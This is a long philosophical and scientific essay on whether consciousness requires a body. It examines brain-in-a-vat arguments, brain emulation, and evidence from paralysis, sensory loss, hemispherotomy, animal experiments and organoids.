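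Stimulating the brain creates new demands for blood and glucose too, so the stimulators can't be separate from the life support. Cosmelli and Thompson infer that the brain has to control the stimulators itself, through loops like the ones through eyes and muscles. In another paper, Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only way to do this is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs, which can be synthetic but not virtual.

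That last inference is weaker than the rest. In the ferret study, the experimenters simulated adult ears by altering sounds as adult ears would, and the young brains responded to the altered sounds. A virtual substitute for a whole body would be vastly harder to make, but the difficulty seems to be computing power.

### A body by another name

The vat now maintains itself, responds to the brain, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore propose the null hypothesis (a default assumption that stands until someone overturns it) that any vat that works well enough will be a surrogate body. By "body" they mean a system, not necessarily made of flesh, that sustains itself and controls its own sensing and acting. This is a demanding version of the idea of a functional body, because it includes self-maintenance.

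They also propose a rival to the brainbound view, the enactive hypothesis that the smallest biological system that can realise creature consciousness is an organism, not a brain or part of one. The organism consists of neural and non-neural systems that interact so closely that neither works properly alone.

One can accept the null hypothesis and reject the enactive one. Perhaps a brain can't function without something like a body, but only the brain is conscious. The physiology mostly supports the null hypothesis, so the enactive hypothesis requires a further argument.

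The null hypothesis could also turn out to be false. *System, Subsystem, Hive*, a paper on where conscious systems begin and end, suggests a test. In some stages of sleep, the brain maintains its activity with almost no outside stimulation. If scientists could produce similar activity in an artificial setting without stimulation, that would be evidence that the body merely provides normal conditions for the brain to work in. So far, brain tissue in a vat has shown only very impoverished activity, as Thompson and Cosmelli would expect. But this is weak evidence about what a whole brain could do, because the tissue lacks most of the brain as well as the body.

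### Can anyone unplug the brain?

The story of the vat is a kind of controlled experiment to test whether experience changes when everything outside the skull changes and everything inside it stays the same. This works only if the inner factors can be unplugged from one set of outer factors and plugged into another. Thompson and Cosmelli take this condition from Hurley's *Varieties of Externalism* (2010), a survey of theories on which the mind depends on things outside the head. They argue that brains don't meet it, because any change in the brain's activity changes what it needs from the body, and any change in the body affects the brain.

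They conclude only that we can't explain consciousness by the brain alone. It could still be true that experience depends only on brain states, so that whenever two people's brains are in the same state, their experiences are the same.

These claims could both be true, as the example of a seesaw shows. Suppose a girl on a seesaw is more frightened the higher she goes, and nothing else affects her fear. The height of her end fixes how frightened she is, but so does the height of her brother's end, because neither end can move without the other. To explain why she is suddenly terrified, we have to mention that her brother sat down hard. Similarly, a perfect match between brain states and experiences wouldn't show that the brain alone explains experience.

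Someone could saw the board in half and lift the girl's end with a crane. She would be just as frightened, which would show that her brother's height had never mattered in itself. Thompson and Cosmelli think nobody can do the equivalent with a brain, because cutting it off from the body changes what it does. That leaves the brainbound view untested but doesn't show that it is false.

Hurley and Noë went further and denied that brain states determine experience. They pointed out that people who wear certain coloured goggles eventually see white things as white again, apparently with different activity in the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli aren't persuaded, because the two patterns of activity might have something in common at a higher level. The example also seems to be the wrong kind, since it involves one experience with two brain states. To refute the claim that brain states determine experience,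 Hurley and Noë would need two different experiences with the same brain state.

It is also odd to use a surrogate body to show that nobody can unplug a brain. If engineers moved Ruth's brain into a surrogate made of pumps and motors, and it carried on as before, they would have unplugged it from one set of outer factors and plugged it into another. This would be good evidence that her experience doesn't depend on a body of flesh, but it wouldn't show whether she needs a body of some kind, since she would have had one throughout. So the argument works against a brain with no functional body, but not against a brain with an artificial one.

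Block's example of a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles involves no engineering. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what this brain includes. If it is only neurons and their connections, without the vessels and supporting cells, they don't see how it could hold together long enough to have an experience. Even if it did, they say, nothing in biology gives us a reason to think it would be a subject of experience.

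But Block could add whatever the brain needs. Chance might assemble a whole brain, with its vessels, support cells and enough oxygen in its blood for a few seconds. Most of the physiology concerns how a brain keeps going, so it has little bearing on one that only has to last a moment. Biology gives us no reason to expect experience in such a brain, but unless we already accept the enactive hypothesis, it also gives us little reason to rule experience out.

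### Part of the mind or support for it?

Even if Ruth's brain needs a surrogate body, the body's role might be only causal. A computer's fan speeds up when the processor works harder, and the processor slows down when the fan can't keep it cool. Although each constantly affects the other, and the calculation would stop without some form of cooling, nobody thinks the fan is part of the calculation.

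Cosmelli and Thompson suggest that if the brain processes crucial for consciousness can't happen without the body, we have reason to think the body's role is constitutive. The fan is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Their better point is that nobody knows how to distinguish what constitutes consciousness from what only supports it. We can tell that the fan isn't part of the calculation because we know what a calculation is. We have no comparable account of consciousness, and in a system where everything affects everything else, which cause seems most important depends on what we are trying to explain. This makes it as hard to establish a constitutive role for the body as to rule one out.

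Thompson and Cosmelli think consciousness is more like digestion than calculation. A stomach outside any body would not be digesting, they say, even if it went through exactly the same internal states as one that is digesting lunch, because digestion requires a body and its surroundings. In the same way, a brain without a body could go through all the right states without experiencing anything.

The analogy works if consciousness is a process that regulates an organism's life, as they believe. Someone who disagrees will say that digestion by definition happens to food, but experience doesn't by definition happen to a body. The analogy is more convincing for perception. If there is no cup, Ruth isn't seeing one, whatever her brain is doing. But she might still have an experience just like seeing a cup, as she could in a dream, and Block's claim is about that experience.

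Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, defends an even stronger claim, that a consciousness like ours necessarily involves all the body's vital systems, out to the skin but no further. Hanna notes that we lose consciousness permanently if a vital organ fails and nothing replaces it, and that a thyroid problem or a surge of adrenaline can change our experience. Someone with the brainbound view would also expect both facts, because organ failure kills the brain and hormones act on it. Hanna also holds that the organs matter because of what they can do, not what they are made of, so an artificial heart with the right causal powers would suffice. On this view, a brain floating in a simple vat might be conceivable, but it wouldn't have a consciousness like ours.

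The vat gives little support to the brainbound view either. Clark imagines that a brain in a vat has lost the area it uses to see motion. Scientists make the vat do that area's job, and the patient sees motion again. This doesn't show that the missing area plays no part in how the rest of us see motion. Likewise, if Ruth is conscious in a vat that does everything her body did, that doesn't show that bodies play no part in consciousness. The vat would work in the same way whether the surrogate is part of her mind or only supports it.

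### Looking for consciousness in cells and milliseconds

Neuroscience may help decide between the two views. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz notes that nobody has found cells outside the brain that track experience, and he gives examples of cells inside it that do. Cells that respond to lines are active when people see illusory lines, and cells that respond to motion are active when people see illusory motion. Prinz doesn't claim to know why brain activity feels like anything, but he thinks that extending consciousness into the surroundings wouldn't explain it.

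Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such cells don't explain why anyone is conscious at all. They look for that explanation in structures deep in the brain, such as the brainstem, which help keep the body alive and are densely connected to it.

But these structures are also parts of the brain. A region might be necessary for consciousness and also regulate the heart without the heart being necessary for consciousness. Showing that the body itself matters would require evidence that changing the body affects whether someone is conscious in a way that its effects on the brain can't explain. If the brain and body really are inseparable, that evidence may be impossible to get.

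Clark argues that the body is too slow to take part in the split-second coordination behind experience. Because the body has mass and takes time to move, Clark says, it filters out rapid changes, much as a wall blocks the high notes of a neighbour's music but lets the bass through. This argument gives a reason to draw the boundary at the brain even if brain and body are closely connected.

Thompson and Cosmelli point out that light gets through the eye quickly, and they also object that Clark assumes perception is an event inside the head. If perceiving is a relationship between a creature and its surroundings, fast brain activity could be a necessary part of it but not the whole. They add that the contents of experience may change quickly, but the background state of being awake changes much more slowly, so Clark's argument doesn't rule out a role for the body in that state. Hanna similarly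 replies that fast processes may account for the kind of consciousness we can reflect on, but there may also be a slower, unreflective kind that involves the whole living body.

Hanna's slower consciousness is hypothetical, and most scientists would call these processes unconscious. The point about wakefulness is stronger, because a slow bodily process could contribute to a slow background state. But that doesn't show that the body does contribute.

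In *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, Vold argues that limits of speed and bandwidth are a poor reason to confine consciousness to the body, because foreseeable technology could remove them by linking a brain to an outside device fast enough. Clark accepts that such links might one day extend the machinery of consciousness. So Clark's argument, if it works, applies to human bodies as they are now, not to every body that a brain could have.

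### What changes when the brain is software?

An emulation of Ruth's brain has no blood supply to maintain. The computer needs electricity and cooling, but the modelled neurons don't need oxygen or glucose. So the need for life support, the best-supported part of the argument, doesn't apply to an emulation.

For an emulated brain, the need for a substitute body becomes a question of accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the argument that hormones and other substances in the blood constantly alter the brain, so a faithful copy of someone's temperament and drives might require a model of that chemistry. If adrenaline affects how Ruth's neurons fire, the emulation needs a value for adrenaline and a way to vary it. Engineers could instead fix it at a normal value. Ruth might then become strangely even-tempered, but her modelled cells wouldn't die. Glucose can't be fixed this way in a living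 brain, because the supply has to keep up with demand.

The brain's spontaneous activity still matters, because an emulation without it wouldn't be accurate. Many of the emulation's commands would be meant for a heart and glands, and without a body it would get no response. If Damasio is right, it would also lack what normally gives people their sense of being someone, although it would start out with the last map Ruth's brain made of her body.

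An emulation needs signals that fit its own movements almost as much as a living brain does. When it tries to turn its head, its view has to change accordingly, or it won't see as Ruth does. But a virtual body suits an emulation better than it suits the living brain in the original story, because engineers can run the emulation and its virtual world at whatever speed the computer allows. A living brain can't wait for a slow computer to work out what it should see next, whereas nothing inside the emulation will seem late even if each modelled second takes an hour. This removes most of Dennett's difficulty, and with it the main reason for insisting on real limbs.

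*Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the bolder claim that even a living brain could in principle have an entirely virtual body and surroundings, as long as they formed a stable loop with it. A virtual body might be enough for sensing and acting, but it couldn't keep the brain alive, because living neurons need real glucose. In this respect, a virtual body suits an emulation better than it suits a living brain.

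Software also allows the unplugging that Thompson and Cosmelli think is impossible with living brains. Engineers could run Ruth's emulation in a virtual body for a minute and record every signal that reached the brain model, along with any random numbers the program used. Then they could restart the brain model from the same starting state, without the body, and play back the recording. On a computer that follows its program exactly, the model would go through the same states, and its movement commands would still fit the recorded signals, even though the commands would no longer move anything.

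Someone with the brainbound view would expect the same experience both times. Someone who thinks experience is like digestion would compare the second run to a stomach without food. The result wouldn't tell us who was right, because if the emulation said during the first run that the tea was hot, it would give the same command to speak during the second. An enactivist could also point out that the recording contains everything the virtual body contributed, so the second run still depends on what that body did earlier. And the playback would work only if the model did exactly the same things again. If it reached for the sugar instead of the tea, the recorded signals would no longer fit. The engineers would have to reconnect a body to respond to whatever Ruth did next.

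The argument's strongest claim about software is that an emulation able to perceive and act freely needs something that responds to it as a body would. This doesn't have to be an exact copy of Ruth's body. Zanichelli and colleagues also report the view that a simple body could be adequate if it provided a working feedback loop with the surroundings and the emulation could adapt to it.

Functionalists can accept all this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if consciousness consists partly of bodily loops, a simulation has to include them, along with the body, the surroundings and the timing that connects them. The body can be virtual or physical. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) imagines an alien white cube that contains a simulated world with an agent living in it, and considers whether people could arrange to meet this agent. If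 they could, the agent would satisfy one of the basic requirements for being a candidate for consciousness, though that doesn't mean it would be conscious.

A virtual body meets at most half of Thompson and Cosmelli's definition. It can give an emulation control over its own sensing and acting, if a virtual room counts as an outside world. A robot can give it the same control in the physical world. But a body in their sense also sustains itself, as autopoietic enactivists require, and neither virtual limbs nor an ordinary robot would do that. Even in a model of Ruth's whole organism, the virtual meals would not keep the computer running. An enactivist who thinks consciousness is a way of staying alive could therefore accept that the emulation acts but deny that it has the kind of body consciousness requires.

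## What happens to the mind when the brain loses contact with the body?

Nobody has kept a conscious human brain alive outside a body. But illness, injury, drugs and surgery can each cut some of the links between a brain and its body, and people who have lost one kind of link can often say what it is like. An emulation of Ruth with no body would lose all of these links at once, so no single case is very close to hers. Taken together, though, we can still learn a good deal from these cases about which links a mind can do without.

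### Awake but unable to move

In the 1940s, anaesthetists were starting to use curare, a plant poison that stops nerves from activating muscles, and they weren't sure whether it also dulled the mind. If it didn't, a patient given curare and too little anaesthetic could be awake during an operation but unable to tell anyone. An anaesthetist named Smith decided to take the drug himself. According to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, colleagues gave him a purified form on 10 January 1946 and recorded his brain's electrical activity from the scalp with an electroencephalogram (EEG). He lost all movement and couldn't breathe without help, but he stayed awake, and afterwards he correctly recalled what people around him had said and done. The team published the result in 1947 as "The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine".

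More people have since been paralysed while awake. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings made between 2006 and 2008 of six volunteers who were awake under complete paralysis. Ten people had volunteered, but four couldn't tolerate a breathing device in the throat while awake. A tight cuff kept the paralysing drug out of one arm for up to 18 minutes, so the volunteers could still communicate with that hand.

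These experiments briefly remove the ability to act, to test whether consciousness depends on it. They don't test whether consciousness depends on feeling the body, because paralysing drugs leave most incoming signals intact, as *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out. The paper also notes that volunteers find it distressing to try to move and fail.

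Locked-in syndrome causes a similar paralysis that can last for decades. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that blocks the brain's commands to the muscles but leaves the person conscious. In the classic form, people can only blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to spell out words. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire and analysed 65 replies. The respondents rated their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Forty-seven (72 per cent) answered zero or above. Still, only 21 per cent spent most of the day on things they considered important, and 58 per cent did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped.

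The survey probably makes life with the syndrome look better than it is, because the unhappiest people may not have replied, carers helped with the answers, and more than half of the respondents had recovered some speech. This matters little to whether a mind can survive paralysis, since the miserable respondents were conscious too. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and how disabled they were at the start didn't predict how they felt at the end.

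Locked-in people can also usually feel their bodies. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of them hadn't told clinical staff about it.

Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, eventually lose control even of their eyes. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* suggests that the lack of interaction at this stage may contribute to cognitive decline, and that being able to communicate can delay it. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man in this state who had electrodes implanted in his brain. He learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing how his neurons fired, which let him choose about one letter a minute. He spelled out sentences, including requests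 for particular food and music.

People can think, feel and want things without making any voluntary movement. This contradicts few enactivists, since hardly any of them think consciousness requires bodily movement at every moment. A sensorimotor theorist can say that locked-in people still know how their sensations would change if they moved. Locked-in people also keep the heartbeat, breathing and metabolism that autopoietic enactivists care about.

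### Living without touch

In 1971, Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher on the island of Jersey, had an illness that destroyed the nerve fibres carrying touch and position sense to his brain from everywhere below his neck. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them. If he wasn't looking at an arm, he didn't know where it was, and it might drift off and hit something.

The neurologist Jonathan Cole studied Waterman for many years and told his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). Waterman taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his limbs and planning each movement. Learning this took months of practice, and the movements never became automatic. If the lights went out while he was standing, he fell over.

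Waterman remained conscious, held down jobs and ran his own life, so a mind can survive the loss of most feeling in the body. But his case also fits Clark's claim that the body shares the work of thinking. Ruth shifts her grip on a hot cup while talking about something else, whereas Waterman has to concentrate on the cup because his thinking must now do some of what his body used to do.

He could still feel pain, heat and cold, though. His head and neck had normal sensation, and the balance organs in his inner ears worked. He also had 19 years of ordinary movement to draw on when he learned to move again.

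### Emotions with less feedback

When people are frightened, their hearts pound and their stomachs tighten. The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that fear is the feeling of these changes rather than their cause. If he was right, people who can't feel most of their bodies should have weaker emotions.

George Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist, studied how losing feeling in the body affects emotion by interviewing 25 men with spinal cord injuries. In his 1966 paper, most of them reported less anger and fear than before they were injured. The loss was greatest in men with injuries high on the spine, who had lost feeling in more of the body. One man said he still acted angry at times, but it was "a mental kind of anger". The men also reported becoming more sentimental, which is harder to explain as a loss of feedback from the body.

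Later studies did not support this. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found that people with spinal injuries reported strong emotions, in some cases stronger than before. Bob Bermond and colleagues found much the same in 37 patients in 1991. Hohmann had no comparison group, and he had asked his subjects to compare their present feelings with ones they remembered from years earlier. Most people anger less easily as they get older anyway.

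This counts against James, but less than it may seem to, because a spinal injury doesn't cut off all feedback. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord. Hormones still reach the brain in the blood, and the facial muscles still send signals when someone scowls.

Pure autonomic failure is a better test in one respect, because the body stops reacting to frightening or exciting events. The disease causes the nerves that adjust heart rate, blood pressure and sweating to degenerate. In 2001, Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan scanned patients' brains during demanding mental and physical tasks and found differences from healthy people in areas that monitor the body. The patients' emotions seemed slightly muted. But in 2004, Heims, Critchley and colleagues tested such patients on a range of tasks, including recognising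 emotions and a gambling game that supposedly depends on gut feelings, and they did about as well as anyone else.

These patients could still feel their organs to some extent, and most had developed the disease in middle age or later, so their brains had decades of experience of the feelings that accompany a pounding heart. Damasio, whose theory gives the body a central role in feeling, similarly proposed that the brain can run an "as-if" loop, in which it imitates the effects of a bodily reaction without having the reaction. An accurate emulation of Ruth would include that loop too. The evidence from these patients suggests that an emulation that got no feedback from a heart might have somewhat flatter emotions, but it gives little reason to think the emulation would have none.

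### Dreams, tanks and phantom limbs

A sleeping person's brain receives much less input from the body than a waking person's does, but it can still produce vivid experiences. Most dreamers feel that they have a body of some kind. Some report that they had none and were only a point from which they saw the dream, or that they hovered at no particular place in it. The philosopher Jennifer Windt has argued from such reports that a dreamer can have a sense of self with no bodily experience beyond that of being located somewhere in space and time.

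In *A Ghost in the Shell or an Anatomically Constrained Phenomenon?*, Zilio (2022) thinks even these dreams are embodied. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, Zilio argues that we always experience things as near or far, to the left or the right, before or after. Things can only have these positions relative to a centre, which Zilio calls a "spatiotemporal body". This body doesn't have to match the living one. For example, someone having an out-of-body experience sees their own body from near the ceiling, so their experience still has a centre, but it is outside their living body.

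Zilio then imagines a brain in a vat whose computer stops simulating any body at all, including any sense of position or orientation. Zilio argues that if the brain still experiences an object, it does so from a point of view and therefore still has a spatiotemporal body. If it has no point of view, it isn't conscious. No possible experience could count against this argument. Every experience may have a point of view, but calling that a body doesn't restore anything the brain has lost. By Zilio's definition, the emulation of Ruth with no body could have a spatiotemporal body just by imagining a cup in front of it.

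Some reports are hard to reconcile even with this weak claim. Zilio cites a study by Fingelkurts and colleagues in which people practised altering their sense of self, and one described "bodilessness with no location or time". The researchers argued that some sense of location must have remained, because activity had risen slightly in a brain network they associate with the self. This reasoning seems backwards, since the only reason to link a network with a feeling is that people report the feeling when the network is active.

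Flotation tanks are only a limited test of what happens when the brain loses contact with the body. A person floating in the dark, in salt water at skin temperature, may lose track of where the body stops and the water begins. But Zilio notes that they still have signals from inside the body, and that touching the side of the tank with a foot immediately restores the usual boundary. In 2018, Justin Feinstein and colleagues found that people with high anxiety became *more* aware of their hearts and breathing while they floated. With less sensation from outside, the signals from inside were easier to notice.

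Phantom limbs are better evidence that the felt body comes from the brain. Most people who lose an arm or leg go on feeling it, sometimes painfully. Some people who never had the limb feel it too, so the feeling is not always left over from years of having one. In 1997, Ronald Melzack and colleagues reported on 125 people who were born without a limb or had lost one before age six. About a fifth of those born without a limb had felt a phantom. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman, A.Z., who was born without forearms or legs and had felt all four missing parts for as long as she could remember. When the team stimulated the movement areas of her brain with magnetic pulses, she felt sensations in her phantom hands.

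So the brain can represent a body part that it has never received a signal from, but this doesn't show that it could represent a whole body it never had. A.Z. had a trunk, a head and upper arms, and had spent her life watching other people use their hands. Four fifths of the people in Melzack's study who were born without a limb had no phantom limb.

### Islands of awareness

A brain that had lost all connection with its body might be conscious without anyone else being able to tell. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, call this an island of awareness, a conscious state that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. A dream doesn't quite qualify, because a noise can enter it or end it. They suggest looking for islands in brains kept functioning outside the skull, in brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, and in parts of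 a patient's brain that surgeons have disconnected but left in place.

Surgeons can treat severe epilepsy that starts on one side of the brain with an operation called hemispherotomy, usually in children. They cut the links between the diseased part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and everything else, including the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to and from the cortex. They leave the isolated tissue in place because removing it causes more complications. Afterwards the child wakes up, talks and plays using the other hemisphere. Only blood and, in some cases, signals from the nose still reach the isolated cortex.

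*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compares EEG recordings of ten awake children before surgery and between six months and three years after it. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the rear part of one in the other three. The researchers mainly measured how steeply signal strength drops from slow brain waves to fast ones. The drop is gentle in people who are awake and steep in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

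In all ten children, the drop over the isolated cortex became steeper after surgery. Compared with activity in 44 children without neurological problems, activity in the isolated cortex fell between N2 and N3, the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected hemisphere looked awake. So half of each child's cortex seemed to have been in something like deep sleep for months or years while the child was awake and active. This state differed from ordinary sleep in that the slow waves were smaller and longer, and the brief bursts of faster activity that the thalamus normally produces during sleep were missing.

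Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious. In the studies they cite, between 12 and 45 per cent of people woken from slow-wave sleep said they had been dreaming. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have large slow waves while they are plainly awake. Electrical activity in the diseased cortex was also a little slow before surgery, and scalp electrodes can miss pockets of different activity underneath.

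Brain scans had suggested more activity in the isolated hemisphere. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes scans of two children. A computer classifier matched the activity in the isolated hemisphere to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show faint or intermittent signs of awareness. More recently, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 26 people who had had the operation to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough to analyse. As a group, those eight still had the network, but they lacked the usual opposition between it and other regions, whose activity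 normally falls when the network's rises.

Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even "necessary" may be too strong. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences and can persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. If so, finding it in an isolated hemisphere is weak evidence for or against consciousness, and the EEG results are better evidence.

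EEG has misled researchers before, though. Halder and colleagues trained a program to tell normal wakefulness from deep sedation using various EEG measures, then tried it on their volunteers who were awake but paralysed. When the program relied on one popular measure of signal complexity, it classed the paralysed volunteers as unaware every time. When it used the strength of alpha waves, a medium-slow rhythm, it was right for 93 per cent of the recordings. Many of the measures had apparently been picking up electrical noise from muscles, which disappears when someone is paralysed. This mistake is unlikely to explain the hemispherotomy results, because Colombo and colleagues excluded the higher frequencies, where muscle noise is worst, and could compare the two sides of the same awake child's head. But a measure can work well on the people researchers developed it with and still fail on unusual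 brains, and brains after hemispherotomy are very unusual.

### Is it the body or the brainstem that keeps the cortex awake?

Along with the body, the isolated cortex lost the thalamus and the brainstem, which help keep the rest of the brain awake. So if it is unconscious, an enactivist can't simply take this as a sign that a brain needs its body. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of the thalamus and brainstem explains the slow waves. In the same operation, the healthy hemisphere lost all its connections with the other one but kept those from below, and it continued to work as usual. An emulation of Ruth's whole brain would have a brainstem and a thalamus, so it wouldn't be in the same position as the isolated cortex.

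Older experiments on cats helped separate the two explanations. In the 1930s, the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through cats' brainstems at different heights. When he cut at the top, through the midbrain, the cortex showed only sleep-like waves. When he cut at the bottom, where the brain meets the spinal cord, the cortex kept alternating between sleep and waking. Bremer thought the first group slept because their brains had lost most of their sensory signals. Then, in the late 1950s, a group in Pisa that included Cesira Batini and Giuseppe Moruzzi cut between these two points, just above where the nerves from the face enter. These brains received no nerve signals from the body apart from sight and smell. Yet the cortex showed waking patterns most of the time, and the cats could follow moving objects by moving their eyes up and down.

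A small stretch of brainstem seems to matter far more for wakefulness than nerve signals from the body do. This is probably the strongest physiological evidence for the brainbound view. But a waking pattern in the cortex doesn't prove experience, and the EEG studies of paralysed people show that experience can occur without one. The cats' brains were also still getting hormones, sugar and oxygen in blood from a living body.

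### Brains without a living body

In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues in Nenad Sestan's laboratory at Yale reported that they had pumped an oxygen-carrying blood substitute through the brains of 32 slaughterhouse pigs for six hours, starting four hours after death. Blood vessels responded to drugs, cells took up oxygen and glucose, and neurons in slices of the tissue could still fire. The team saw no coordinated electrical activity across the brain of the kind that goes with awareness, so the experiment does not show what happens to a mind without a body.

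The team had designed the experiment to prevent such activity, so its absence does not count against the brainbound view. The fluid contained a drug that reduces neuron firing, and the researchers were ready to use anaesthetic and cooling if signs of awareness appeared. The pigs had also been dead for four hours. The experiment shows that machinery can replace a body's blood supply well enough to keep cells alive, which is the life-support part of Thompson and Cosmelli's vat. It does not show whether the brain could have woken up.

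A 2023 experiment at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center came closer to keeping a brain active on artificial support. The researchers separated the blood flow to anaesthetised pigs' heads from the rest of the circulation and ran it through a computer-controlled pump that copied the animal's pulse. The brain's electrical activity changed little for several hours. The pigs' nerves were still attached, so this is roughly the reverse of the experiment on the cats, and nobody has yet combined the two.

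Organoids have never had a body to lose. They are clumps of tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that grow from human stem cells and form some of the cell types and layers of a developing brain. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues found that after several months their cortical organoids produced bursts of coordinated activity, with some features in common with the EEGs of premature babies. But an organoid has nothing like the structure of a whole brain, and a few shared features of timing are a long way from a shared state of mind. If today's organoids aren't conscious, that could be because they are small, immature, or missing a brainstem, as much as because they have no body. (Whether people should treat them cautiously anyway is an ethical question.)

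### Growing a mind and keeping one

Organoids also differ from all the other cases in how they developed. Colombo and colleagues note that isolated cortex developed as part of a human brain in contact with a body and the world, so some of the arguments against consciousness in organoids don't apply to it. A brain might need a body to develop a mind but not to keep one.

| Case | Can it act? | Nerve signals from the body | Blood from a living body? | Has it had a body? |
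| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curare or locked-in syndrome | Hardly or not at all | Mostly intact | Yes | Yes |
| Ian Waterman | Yes | No touch or position sense below the neck | Yes | Yes |
| Cats cut through the middle of the brainstem | Eyes only | Sight and smell only | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated human cortex | No | None, or smell only | Yes | Yes |
| Perfused pig brain | No | None | No | Yes |
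| Organoid | No | None | No | No |
| Emulation of Ruth with no body | No | None | No, though engineers could model its effects | The original did |

Every row with a clearly conscious person has "yes" in the last two columns. So there is good evidence that an adult mind can survive without acting, or without much of its bodily feeling, but almost no evidence about a mind that never had a body.

Some evidence suggests that development does depend on the body. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten walked around a small carousel and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kittens learned to put out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid what looked like a steep drop. The passive kittens caught up within a couple of days once they could run about freely. They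 had missed seeing the view change as a result of their own movements, which is what matters for perception according to O'Regan and Noë's theory.

Evidence from children with severe spinal muscular atrophy makes it unlikely that a human mind needs much muscular activity to develop. The disease weakens their muscles from infancy, and some never sit up or crawl, yet Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found in 2002 that children and adolescents with the condition had normal intelligence. These children can still feel their bodies, move their eyes and get other people to fetch things for them, so they are not an example of growing up without a body.

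Ruth's brain had developed before it was scanned, so the main question for an emulation of her is how much input she needs to keep her mind going. Building a brain model from scratch and expecting it to learn would be harder. Even a copied mind might not last forever without a body, though, because the brain adapts to the input it receives. Researchers suspect that completely locked-in patients decline, and an emulation with nothing to respond to for years may decline in the same way, but more severely.

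### An experiment that could tell them apart

People have lost movement, touch, bodily reactions and the feeling of having a body, one at a time, and stayed conscious. This supports the brainbound view, since no particular link between brain and body seems to be indispensable. But it doesn't show that people could lose every link and stay conscious, just as surviving the loss of either kidney doesn't show that a person could survive losing both. Enactivists can fairly point out that nobody has lost every link, and that the blood has kept carrying signals from the body to the brain in every conscious case. The sleeping cortex of hemispherotomy patients isn't good evidence for enactivism, though, because it has also lost its connection to the brainstem.

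The most informative observation would come from a whole brain, including the brainstem, that was cut off from the body's nerves and blood and then reconnected. If doctors could do this to Ruth for an hour, blocking every nerve between her brain and her body while a machine supplied her brain and kept its blood chemistry constant, they could ask her about it afterward. If she described an hour of thinking and wondering what was going on, that would be strong evidence against the enactive hypothesis that the smallest conscious system is an organism. If she remembered nothing, the result would be less conclusive, because she might have been conscious without storing any memories.

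Researchers would therefore want a test they could use during the hour. For isolated hemispheres, Bauer and colleagues suggest the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complicated the brain's response is when the cortex is stimulated, usually with a magnetic pulse. In someone who is awake or dreaming, the pulse sets off a long and varied pattern of activity across many regions. In deep dreamless sleep, the response is simpler. The test doesn't require sensory signals to reach the brain, and Halder and colleagues think muscle activity probably affects it less than it affects ordinary EEG measures. GIGA's *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a reply to Bayne and colleagues, questions whether signs of complexity would show that an isolated brain was aware. Researchers have checked the index against people with bodies, who could later say whether they had been conscious.

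If Ruth's brain fell into a sleep-like state despite having its brainstem, the next step would be to feed it artificial signals. If a recording of somebody's heartbeat and breathing woke it, then a conscious brain needs bodily signals but not a body, and a fairly simple program could supply them to an emulation. If the brain woke only when the signals responded to its own activity, it needs something more like Thompson and Cosmelli's surrogate body, which could still be virtual. There would be reason to think the brain had been missing life itself only if every artificial source failed, however accurate, and a living body succeeded.

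## Does consciousness need a living body, or would a simulated one do?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists, known as biological naturalists, hold that only living things can be conscious. They would expect every artificial body to fail and a living one to succeed. If they are right, engineers could model Ruth's whole body, including her heart, hormones and metabolism, and the model would still feel nothing, because it would not be alive.

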